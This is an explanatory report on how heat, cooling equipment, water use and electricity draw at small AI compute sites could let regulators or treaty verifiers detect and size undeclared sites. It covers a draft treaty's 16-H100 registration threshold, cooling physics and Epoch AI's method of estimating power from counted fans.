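# Cooling Equipment, Water Use and Visible Heat at Small AI Compute Sites

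## Why does the heat from a small AI site matter to outsiders?

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers with their power supply and cooling. Organisations that develop artificial intelligence fill theirs with specialised chips, commonly counted using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. Engineers usually state a data centre's size by its IT power, which is the electricity drawn by servers and network equipment, excluding cooling, lighting and everything else in the building. A small site has an IT power of about 10 megawatts (MW) or less. It can be anything from a couple of servers in a back room to a purpose-built hall with thousands of chips.

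An AI site of any size turns its electricity into heat and has to release that heat outdoors for as long as the computers run. Much of the cooling equipment stands on roofs, in yards and against outside walls, where people with no access to the computers can see it, hear it and sometimes photograph it in infrared. They can also look up its permits. This makes cooling useful to a verifier, a regulator, treaty body or state that checks whether operators have declared their compute sites and follow the rules.

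### Electricity in, heat out

A computer does no lasting mechanical or chemical work, so all the electricity used by its chips, memory and power supplies becomes heat. CleanTechnica's *Liquid Loops, Urban Warmth* (2025) states that every megawatt-hour that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A chip's thermal design power is the most heat that its cooling must be able to remove. Manufacturers generally calculate a server's rated electrical power by adding up the thermal design power of every component (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026), so the power rating is in effect a heat rating.

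An outsider who could measure all the heat leaving a site would therefore know how much electricity it was using and, roughly, how much computing was going on, though not how many chips were installed. Smith and colleagues assume, based on laboratory measurements, that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. Industry experts told them that the share could reach 50% in centres that keep servers ready for quick replies, so the power used by idle servers is uncertain.

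Heat leaves a data centre in several steps, and *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) advises readers to "follow the heat" through them. Air or liquid carries it out of the racks, a second loop of chilled water often takes it across the building, and a final loop releases it outside, which is called heat rejection. Most data centres release the heat into outdoor air, but a site can also send it to a body of water, the ground, or a customer such as a neighbouring building that needs warmth.

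Fans, pumps and compressors also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as a site's total electricity use divided by its IT electricity use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* gives 1.1 to 1.8 as the usual range for modern data centres. The overhead also becomes heat, so a site with 1 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.5 releases 1.5 MW of heat.

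### One large site and many small ones

Training a leading AI model has normally meant putting thousands of chips in one building. The chips all work on a single version of the model and exchange corrections after each batch of data, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes, and short distances keep those exchanges fast. In distributed training, sites can be farther apart because each one keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps before swapping updates with the others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces the approach to local SGD, a 2019 technique that averages the copies after a set number of independent steps and cuts communication by a factor equal to that number. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo, a version for language models, in 2023. Rahman concludes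 that a determined developer could train large models on clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and inspections together could restore much of a regulator's visibility.

Small sites are difficult for a verifier partly because there are so many places to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A load of 0.1 MW is no larger than that of many ordinary businesses, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers. A well-staffed agency could check 1,300 buildings one by one, but not millions. If the chips from a single 10 MW site were split into groups of 16, they would fill more than six hundred places, each with its own address, meter and air conditioner.

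Using more sites also increases the evader's risk of exposure, because more electricians, technicians and landlords might talk. Parshall therefore sets the inspector the goal of finding at least one site in a hidden network, not all of them.

Someone would have to search for the sites that house AI chips already in use with no known owner. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and distributed training lets many data centres act as one. Their argument is strong for chips that have not yet been sold but weaker for those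 already in use, and they also want some monitoring of data centres.

### The 16-chip threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest detailed answer to how small a site a verifier should care about. This draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. No government has adopted it. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing) and require supervision of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>.

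To make those limits enforceable, the draft would require states to register every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and keep the chips in declared facilities open to inspection. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more chip memory, than 16 H100s. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they run workloads together.

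Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips, running at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the supervised level of training and about two years to reach the banned level. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. The researchers expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they say 8 might become necessary.

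The duty to register begins above 16 H100s, so an owner may keep exactly 16 unregistered as long as those chips do not join others in a common workload or take part in prohibited training. An outside observer cannot tell from an air conditioner on the wall whether the chips are doing either.

### Three example sites

This report uses three sites as running examples. The smallest has 16 H100s, the most a site could have without being registered under the draft. The other two have 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with about 1 MW and about 10 MW.

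| Chips (H100-equivalents) | IT power | Total electricity at the meter | US households with the same average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 16 kW | about 26 kW (range 21–34 kW) | about 20 |
| about 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.1–1.8 MW | about 900–1,500 |
| about 10,000 | 10 MW | 11–18 MW | about 9,000–15,000 |

The meter figures for the two larger sites come from applying the usual PUE range. The figure for the smallest comes from Parshall. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip and 16 kW for the site. Cooling adds another 30 to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. An average American household draws 1.2 kW, which is the basis for the comparison with some 20 homes.

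The estimate of 16 kW for the servers is well supported. The heaviest jobs in the measurements Parshall cites averaged 76% of the server's rating, which would give 15.5 kW. The cooling estimate is less certain. Adding 60% for cooling corresponds to a PUE of 1.6, which is within the usual range, but Parshall's upper value corresponds to 2.1, well above it. Two servers in a converted office with ordinary air conditioners could plausibly have a PUE that high.

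The 26 kW figure also applies to a site that trains models around the clock. The same chips might instead be used for inference, answering users' requests with a finished model. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 AI servers reach about 80% utilisation in training and 20% in inference. Using their figure for an idle server and Parshall's for a busy one, average IT power for the 16 chips would be about 14 kW in training and between 6 and 7 kW in inference.

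### Who can look, and from where

Neighbours are the closest to a small AI site but have the least information about it. They may notice a new outdoor unit, a steady hum or fog on a cold morning, but they have no records to check these signs against. The time of year can help them, because a cooling unit running at full output in January is unusual on most residential streets. Parshall estimates that 16 chips in a private home would probably need a second air conditioner, and that it would have to run all year.

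An electricity company knows how much power a site draws, even though it can't see the equipment. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use every hour or every 15 minutes, according to Parshall. Sacramento's municipal utility has given police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what the smallest example site would draw. Privacy law limits such searches in some countries. In the United States, privacy law protects homes more strongly than business premises.

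Local officials have building permits on file and can send someone to visit the site. National authorities can also use compulsory reporting of chip clusters, chip distributors' sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations, according to Scher and colleagues. No other observer has such wide access, but it ends at the border and does little to help other countries if the government concerned is the one hiding the site.

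Journalists and independent researchers depend on public information. Epoch AI combined permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large sites, but those sites hold only 15% of the leading AI chips. Press interest has grown, with Masanet counting about 8,000 English-language news stories on data centres and water use in 2021 and more than 24,000 in 2025. Many large operators still do not disclose their water use, least of all for individual data centres.

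A foreign state can use satellites without asking anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that its other tools depend on access. Aircraft and drones need permission to enter the airspace, electricity records require the utility's cooperation, and instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling machinery must be near the suspected building. These tools can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search for unknown ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let each party use satellite, aerial and thermal imagery, among other means, to check on the others, and it also provides for short-notice inspections.

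### Finding a site, sizing it and learning what it computes

Much of the confusion about what cooling can prove comes from treating three tasks as one: finding an undeclared site, estimating its computing capacity, and learning what its chips are doing. Parshall borrows two terms from arms control for the first and third tasks. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that known chips do what their owner declared. Scher and Thiergart likewise treat locating computing hardware and checking its use as separate goals with separate methods.

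To find a site, an observer has to tell its cooling equipment apart from that of other buildings. This is easier at 10 MW than at 1 MW and may be impossible at 16 kW.

Heat is best suited to estimating a site's size, because nearly all the electricity the site uses becomes heat. Even so, the errors add up. Suppose a verifier somehow establishes that a building releases 26 kW. Parshall's range for cooling puts the IT power anywhere between 12 and 20 kW. The computing capacity then depends on the chip generation. A newer eight-chip Nvidia server, the DGX B200, has the capacity of about 18 H100s and draws only about 18 kW at the meter, including cooling. The 26 kW could therefore represent anywhere from 12 to 31 H100-equivalents, or more if the servers were partly idle. The verifier could say with some confidence that this is not a 1 MW site, but could not tell from the heat alone whether its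 owner had to register it, because the registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders will find it hardest to establish what the chips compute. Sustained power draw looks much the same for AI training as for climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate an electricity meter that takes 20 readings a second, and find that the rhythm of the power draw can separate training from inference. Little of that rhythm is likely to survive in the exhaust air. *A Control Co-Design Framework to Optimize Sustainability* (2026) models a server rack as a mass that stores heat, which electrical power warms and moving air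 cools with a delay. Changes within a fraction of a second therefore blur together, and an observer at the outdoor unit would measure roughly a running average.

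## How does each cooling method get rid of heat?

An operator chooses cooling equipment by comparing how warm the outdoor air gets with how cool the servers have to stay. Heat flows on its own only from something warmer to something cooler, so a radiator and fans are enough if the servers can be cooled with air or liquid that is warmer than the outdoor air. Otherwise, the operator has to evaporate water or run a compressor.

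### Dry-bulb and wet-bulb limits

Ordinary air temperature is also called the dry-bulb temperature, because a dry thermometer measures it. Equipment that only blows outdoor air over a coil can't cool a liquid below this temperature. In practice the liquid stays somewhat warmer than the air, because heat flows more slowly as their temperatures get closer. Engineers call this difference the approach, and Masanet uses a rule of thumb of 5 °C. On a 30 °C day, a dry radiator therefore supplies liquid at about 35 °C.

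Evaporation lowers the minimum temperature a cooling system can reach, because water absorbs heat from whatever it touches as it turns into vapour. A thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb settles at the wet-bulb temperature, where the heat lost to evaporation balances the heat gained from the surrounding air. In dry air this can be 20 °C below the dry-bulb temperature. In fully humid air the two are equal, so evaporation does not lower the minimum.

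On a desert afternoon at 40 °C and 15% relative humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21 °C. If every device has an approach of 5 °C, a dry radiator supplies liquid at 45 °C, and a cooling tower, which evaporates water, supplies it at 26 °C. Water can also be sprayed into the air ahead of a dry radiator. If the spray closes 70% of the gap between the air temperature and the wet-bulb temperature, the radiator receives air at about 27 °C and supplies liquid at 32 °C. Servers that take in air at 25 °C, a typical setting, would need a compressor with any of these devices. Servers that accept liquid at 45 °C could use the dry radiator alone, but with no margin.

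Humidity reduces the benefit of evaporation. At 35 °C and 70% relative humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 30 °C, so the tower cools to 35 °C and the radiator to 40 °C. That 5 °C advantage compares with 19 °C in the desert. Towers work best in dry places, where water is often scarce.

A compressor can cool below both limits. It can chill water to 10 °C on a 40 °C day, but it uses more electricity as the temperature difference between the cold side and the outdoor air grows.

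### How much air carries away 1 MW?

Releasing a site's heat outdoors takes a lot of air. The heat an air stream carries is its mass flow multiplied by the specific heat of air (about 1.005 kilojoules per kilogram per degree) and by the rise in its temperature. For 1 MW, or 1,000 kilojoules per second, and air that warms by 10 °C:

1,000 ÷ (1.005 × 10) ≈ 100 kg of air per second

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so this is 83 cubic metres per second, enough to replace all the air in a 100-square-metre flat every three seconds. The flow is proportional to the heat, so the 10 MW example site needs about 830 cubic metres per second for its computers alone, and the 16 kW site needs about 1.3. Letting the air warm by 20 °C halves these figures.

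Fans could push that air through a small opening at high speed, but this would use a lot of electricity. A fan's power draw rises with the cube of its speed, as Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) note in their model of cooling systems in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*. A fan at half speed moves half the air on an eighth of the power, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the electricity. They also make less noise, so designers prefer many large, slow fans. If each fan moves 6 cubic metres per second, a plausible figure for one about 90 cm across, the 1 MW site needs 14 of them and the 10 MW site about 140. The 1 MW site also needs 33 square metres of coil to let 83 cubic metres of air through per second at an air speed of 2.5 metres per second.

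### Direct-expansion units and air-cooled chillers

A direct-expansion unit is an ordinary air conditioner, and its cooling cycle uses no water. Warm air from the servers passes over an indoor coil, where a refrigerant absorbs heat as it boils at low pressure. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The vapour then flows to a condenser outside, where a fan blows air over the coil and the refrigerant gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the liquid's pressure before it returns indoors.

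The condenser releases both the heat from the room and the heat from the electricity the compressor uses. If a unit moves 3 kW of heat for every 1 kW it draws, the 16 kW site would need a little over 5 kW for cooling. Its condenser would then release about 21 kW, which matches the low end of the range for that site's total electricity. Older or poorly matched units move less heat for each kilowatt they draw.

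Direct expansion is most common at small sites, but manufacturers also offer it for larger ones. Vertiv (2025), which makes power and cooling equipment, published a design for liquid-cooled AI servers with two cooling options. One uses three outdoor chillers. The other uses thirteen outdoor condensers connected to indoor units that transfer the servers' heat directly from liquid to refrigerant. The number of outdoor machines can therefore vary widely for the same computers.

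An air-cooled chiller runs the same refrigeration cycle but makes cold water, which pumps send around the building to collect heat. Its compressors, condenser coils and fans are usually in one outdoor unit. Water is easier to pipe over long distances than refrigerant, so chillers suit buildings with several rooms of equipment.

The Paris version of Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure™ Reference Design 99* uses packaged chillers with about 5 MW of cooling capacity, designed for outdoor temperatures up to 39.3 °C. The chillers supply water at 20–21 °C to the equipment that cools room air, and at 31 °C to the liquid-cooled servers. Warmer water saves electricity because the compressor works across a smaller temperature difference. According to an industry estimate, raising the temperature of a chiller plant by one degree cuts cooling energy costs by about 4%. The design also includes 28 cubic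 metres of stored water, which lasts five minutes if the chillers fail, so a busy AI site can hold back its heat only briefly before it has to release it outdoors.

Many chillers, including those in this design, have a "free cooling" mode. When the weather is cold enough, outdoor air cools the water directly and the compressors switch off. A chiller can therefore draw a lot of power in July and very little in January, even though the computers it cools work at the same rate.

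### Outside air, dry coolers and water sprays

The simplest method brings outdoor air to the servers. Fans draw it in through filters, push it through the racks and blow it out through openings in the wall or roof. This works whenever the outdoor air is cooler than the servers' intake limit. Lenovo, for example, allows air between 10 and 35 °C into the racks it builds around Nvidia's GB300 chips and recommends fine filters for any air entering the building. In winter, an operator can mix in warm exhaust to keep the intake above the minimum. In hot weather, a spray or wet pad can cool the incoming air, or a conventional cooling system can take over. However, all the air in the calculation above has to pass through the building, along with any dust, smoke and moisture it carries.

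A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans that removes heat without bringing outdoor air into the building. Pumps circulate water, usually mixed with antifreeze, between the building and the outdoor coils, and air blowing over the coils carries off the heat. A dry cooler has no compressor and evaporates no water. It uses electricity to run the fans and pumps, and on a cool day the fans can turn slowly because heat passes easily from hot coolant to cold air. But a dry cooler cannot cool the water below the outdoor dry-bulb temperature, so it cannot by itself cool a room full of air-cooled servers through a hot summer.

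A dry cooler with "adiabatic assist" can work in hotter weather because it wets the incoming air or a pad in front of the coils on hot days. This cools the air toward its wet-bulb temperature before it reaches the coils. The operator can leave the water off for the rest of the year. Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 109*, for three clusters of Nvidia GB200 racks, has outdoor coolers of this kind.

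Sellers often describe these systems as "closed loop", which outsiders easily mistake to mean that they use no water. Masanet warns against this inference. The liquid inside the pipes circulates in a closed loop, but any water sprayed on the outside of the pipes still evaporates, and even a fully dry system needs water to fill it. Someone checking an operator's claim should ask whether water evaporates on the air side of the coil.

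### Cooling towers with water-cooled chillers

Many large conventional data centres move heat outdoors in more steps. Air from the servers warms a loop of chilled water, a chiller takes the heat out of that loop, and a second loop carries it from the chiller's condenser to a cooling tower on the roof or beside the building. The chiller can be in an indoor plant room, out of sight. In the tower, the warm water falls as a spray while fans draw outdoor air up through it. A small part of the water evaporates and cools the rest, which collects at the bottom and flows back to the chiller. The air leaves warmer and much more humid, and in cold weather it can form a visible plume.

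Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about 2,400 kilojoules, as much heat as 240 kg of air carries away when it warms by 10 °C. A cooling tower can therefore be more compact than dry equipment for the same load. But it needs a steady supply of make-up water, regular treatment and cleaning, and a drain for blowdown, the mineral-laden water that operators bleed off before scale builds up. A 16 kW site could hardly justify this plumbing and upkeep, but a 10 MW site can spread the cost over a large load.

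In a closed-circuit tower, the coolant stays inside a coil while a separate stream of water wets the coil's outer surface. Keeping the two apart protects liquid-cooled servers from dirt and scale, but the tower still cools by evaporation.

Cooling with a tower uses water but saves electricity. A chiller that rejects heat to a tower receives water close to the wet-bulb temperature, so its compressor needs less power than one that rejects heat to hot, dry air. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) quote a figure for a technology company's planned campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand by 25–35% at the summer peak. That figure is for peak demand at very large sites in a hot state.

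With liquid-cooled servers, evaporative and dry cooling can use about the same amount of energy over a whole year. Zhang and colleagues simulated both methods in 19 climate zones with coolant at between 20 and 50 °C. PUE ranged from 1.07 to 1.18 with evaporation and from 1.07 to 1.19 without, and the dry system had the lower value in 76% of the combinations. In the model, a tower's spray pumps draw the same power all year, while a dry cooler's fans slow down in mild weather and need very little. The result depends on that assumption about the pumps and on efficient electrical equipment, but it means that a low PUE is poor evidence that a site evaporates water.

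### What liquid cooling changes

Air cooling has reached its practical limits in the densest racks, according to ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose temperature standards the industry follows. Liquid can carry far more heat than the same volume of air. AMD's Helios, a rack of AI chips, needs 385 litres of coolant a minute to remove up to 245 kW, according to the hardware news site ServeTheHome. Removing the same heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 1.2 million litres a minute.

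In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the processors. It then passes through a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that transfers the heat to a separate water loop and sends the cooled liquid back. The water loop runs to the outdoor equipment. In immersion cooling, the whole server sits in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. In some systems, the fluid boils at the chip's surface and condenses above it. A heat exchanger then transfers the heat to a water loop, much as a coolant distribution unit does.

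A liquid-cooled site usually still needs a dry cooler, chiller or cooling tower outdoors. Liquid moves heat out of the server more efficiently, but the same amount of heat still has to leave the building. Supermicro, for example, builds liquid-cooled AI servers and also sells cooling towers and dry coolers for sites of 1 to 50 MW.

Supermicro (2025) offers liquid-to-air units of 180 or 240 kW for its GB200 racks and lists them as needing no facility water. Each unit is a radiator that stands beside the rack and releases heat into the room, where the building's air conditioning has to remove it. An office with one of these units would need far more outdoor cooling capacity than an ordinary office. Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* promotes another product for existing buildings, with sealed liquid cooling inside each server chassis and no facility plumbing,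 but that product also has to pass its heat on to something.

Most liquid-cooled sites also keep a conventional air-cooling system, because the plates cover only the hottest parts. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* describes a prefabricated data centre with an IT power of 1.2 MW, close to the middle example site, in which liquid removes 76% of the heat and air 24%. The air system has to remove nearly 290 kW, as much heat as 18 sites the size of the smallest example produce.

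Nvidia's plans for the newer GB300 are similar. Yang (2025), in *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, gives requirements for a 1.25 MW unit with 576 AI chips. It needs about 1,000 litres of coolant a minute at 40 °C, plus 32,000 cubic feet of air a minute (15 cubic metres per second) at 35 °C for everything the coolant doesn't reach. On the 40 °C desert afternoon, no dry equipment could supply air at 35 °C, so even this mostly liquid-cooled site would need a compressor or some evaporation.

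### Coolant temperatures of current servers

The maximum allowed coolant temperature determines which outdoor machine a liquid-cooled site needs. This limit has risen quickly and is now between 40 and 45 °C for the leading AI systems, according to manufacturers' documents from 2025 and 2026.

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, goes furthest in using liquid cooling. Its coolant can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026). Liquid cools every component, and the servers contain no fans. Supermicro (2025) also allows up to 45 °C in its second-generation liquid-cooled servers. For AMD's Helios, the cooling company Motivair describes a design that supplies the servers at 40 °C from a facility loop at 36 °C. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) gives the design's maximum IT power as 10.4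 MW, almost exactly that of the largest example site, with liquid removing up to 84% of the heat.

| System | Coolant temperature at the server | Heat leaving by liquid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX B300 (one server, 14.5 kW) | None; air-cooled | 0% | Yang |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (one rack, 135 kW) | 25–45 °C | About 90% | Lenovo |
| AMD Helios (one rack, up to 246 kW) | 40 °C | Up to 84% | Motivair, Fierce Network |
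| Nvidia Rubin | Up to 45 °C | 100% | Parker |

The DGX B300 is relevant to the smallest sites because it is a current product with eight advanced chips, draws nearly as much power as the 16 kW example site, and needs only cool air to remove its heat. Liquid cooling is now standard in large racks, but air-cooled servers are still sold.

Warmer coolant has to flow faster. Lenovo specifies 59 litres a minute per GB300 rack for coolant supplied at 25 °C and 177 litres a minute at 45 °C. Calculating from the rack's heat output gives an exit temperature of about 55 °C in both cases, a rise of about 30 °C in the first and 10 °C in the second. Tripling the flow through the rack takes about 24 times the pumping power, but that is still well below 1% of the rack's power use and much less than a compressor needs.

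By the 5 °C rule of thumb, a dry cooler can supply 45 °C coolant in outdoor air of up to 40 °C. A heat exchanger between the server loop and the outdoor loop lowers that limit. In the Helios design, the exchanger takes 4 °C, so the dry coolers must deliver 36 °C water. They can do this unaided only up to about 31 °C outdoors, which is why the design adds sprays. A Rubin site with the same 4 °C loss would reach its limit at 36 °C outdoors, so it would need extra cooling on the desert afternoon after all.

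Such afternoons are rare in most of the world. Zhang and colleagues found that sites in every climate zone could do without chillers for 99.5% of the year with coolant at 33 °C if they used evaporation, or 49 °C if they used dry coolers. Of the 57 cities they tested individually, only Abu Dhabi needed warmer coolant. With coolant at 45 °C, dry coolers alone would be enough for 99.5% of the year across 77% of the world's land area. These results broadly support an Nvidia cooling director's claim, quoted by Parker, that Rubin sites might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates.

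The remaining half a percent still comes to 44 hours a year, on the hottest days. An operator who can't slow the computers during those hours has to install sprays or a backup chiller that stands idle for most of the year. A chiller on the roof therefore doesn't prove that the servers need cold water, and the servers may be running even when it is silent.

Operators may also keep the coolant cooler than the servers require, because chips leak more current as they warm up and so draw more power. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, which used measurements from current chips and evaporative cooling, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Some sites with the newest racks still have compressors outside for other reasons. For example, a Schneider Electric design for the GB300, which Motivair describes, uses high-temperature chillers.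 A verifier who knows the server model can therefore rule out some outdoor equipment but can't predict exactly what the operator installed.

### The methods compared

Cost mostly determines which size of site each method suits. A direct-expansion unit is cheap to buy and any air-conditioning firm can install it, but its compressor is expensive to run around the clock. Chillers, dry coolers and towers need pipes, pumps and engineering, and the savings justify that expense as the load grows. The last column below is a rough guide based on these differences and the sizes manufacturers sell, and local water and electricity prices can change it considerably. The other ratings compare the methods at the same heat load. Direct-to-chip and immersion cooling have no outdoor signature of their own, so their plume and most of their outdoor noise depend on the equipment that releases the heat outside.

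| Method | Outdoor equipment | Electricity overhead | Water use | Plume | Noise outdoors | Usual site size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-expansion units | Condensers with fans | High; compressors run most of the time | None | None | Moderate; adds up with many units | A few kW to about 1 MW |
| Outside-air cooling | Intake and exhaust openings, sometimes large fans | Low in cool weather | None, or some for humidifying and sprays | Rare | Low to moderate | About 100 kW upwards, in cool, clean air |
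| Air-cooled chillers | Packages of compressors, coils and fans | Moderate to high; lower with free cooling | Filling only | None | High | About 200 kW to 10 MW and above |
| Dry coolers | Banks of radiators and fans | Low | Filling only | None | Moderate; highest on hot days | About 100 kW upwards, with warm coolant |
| Dry coolers with sprays | The same, with pads or nozzles and a water supply | Low | Low to moderate; mostly on hot days | Rare | Moderate | About 1 MW upwards |
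| Cooling towers with water-cooled chillers | Towers; chillers often indoors | Moderate | High | Common in cold or humid weather | Moderate to high | Several MW upwards |
| Direct-to-chip liquid cooling | A dry cooler, chiller or tower | Low with warm coolant; 25–56% less cooling energy than air cooling | Depends on outdoor equipment | Depends on outdoor equipment | Depends on outdoor equipment | One rack (about 130 kW) upwards |
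| Immersion cooling | A dry cooler, chiller or tower | Low with warm coolant | Depends on outdoor equipment | Depends on outdoor equipment | Depends on outdoor equipment | Tens of kW upwards; less common |

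## How small a site can be recognised from its cooling equipment?

Each cooling method puts different machines outdoors, and many of them are large enough to count in an aerial photograph. Researchers use these counts to estimate the power of AI data centres, mostly those of 100 MW or more. At 10 MW, the cooling equipment can still distinguish a site from its neighbours. At 1 MW it looks like the equipment on a hospital or a hotel, and at 16 kW it looks like an ordinary air conditioner.

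### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains step by step how to estimate a data centre's power from pictures of its cooling equipment. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the team starts with cooling equipment because it often has little direct information about a site's power. The team wants to know the power first because computing capacity and cost follow from it.

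To check that a building is a data centre, the researchers first look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. They then identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers usually stand in blocks with a few very large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and concluded that these were air-cooled chillers.

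They then count the units and the fans on each one, which works best with images in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less. A statistical model turns these observations into cooling capacity. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. Two formulas complete the estimate:

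IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power. Peak PUE is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power. It is slightly higher than the yearly average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

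One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document for the site states the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 US gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

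144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit only confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would imply IT power of between 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists just 79 MW per building. Spare towers, or towers sized for later expansion, could explain the gap. Someone with only the photograph and the formulas would have overestimated the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

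### How accurate are the estimates?

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, the model gave between 77% and 118% of a separate estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site estimated at 10 MW would usually be between 7 and 14 MW.

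These error figures are probably too optimistic for small sites. Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, and it has worked almost entirely with sites far above 10 MW. Spare machines also distort the count more at a small site. Two spares alongside twenty working chillers add 10% to the apparent capacity, but one spare alongside a single working chiller doubles it. Analysts usually can't tell from a photograph which machine is the spare.

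The largest error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the type of equipment. Its cooling tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, but the machines were air-cooled condensers. A fan in a wet tower can remove several times as much heat as the same fan blowing over a dry coil, so mistaking dry equipment for wet inflates the estimate. The same mistake would be harder to notice at a small site, where it might turn 3 MW into a plausible 10 MW.

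Some large data centres have almost no visible cooling equipment, so its absence does not currently rule out a large AI site, still less a small one. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's model does not cover these buildings, whose cooling is hard to analyse from directly above. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

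Estimates also change as new evidence comes in. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its power estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from 184 to 170 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*. On the same day it cut the estimated computing capacity of another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but lowered the power estimate by only 1%. The computing estimate fell further because Epoch AI changed its view of which chips the site contained, which it could not have done by counting fans.

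### Which sites does the method reach?

Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 MW each. The smallest are below 50 MW. These figures are for capacity, and average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

The database held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, the share Koopmanschap and Barten cite. By September 2026 it held 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December it held 46%. The 46% figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% because nobody knows exactly how many chips are in use worldwide.

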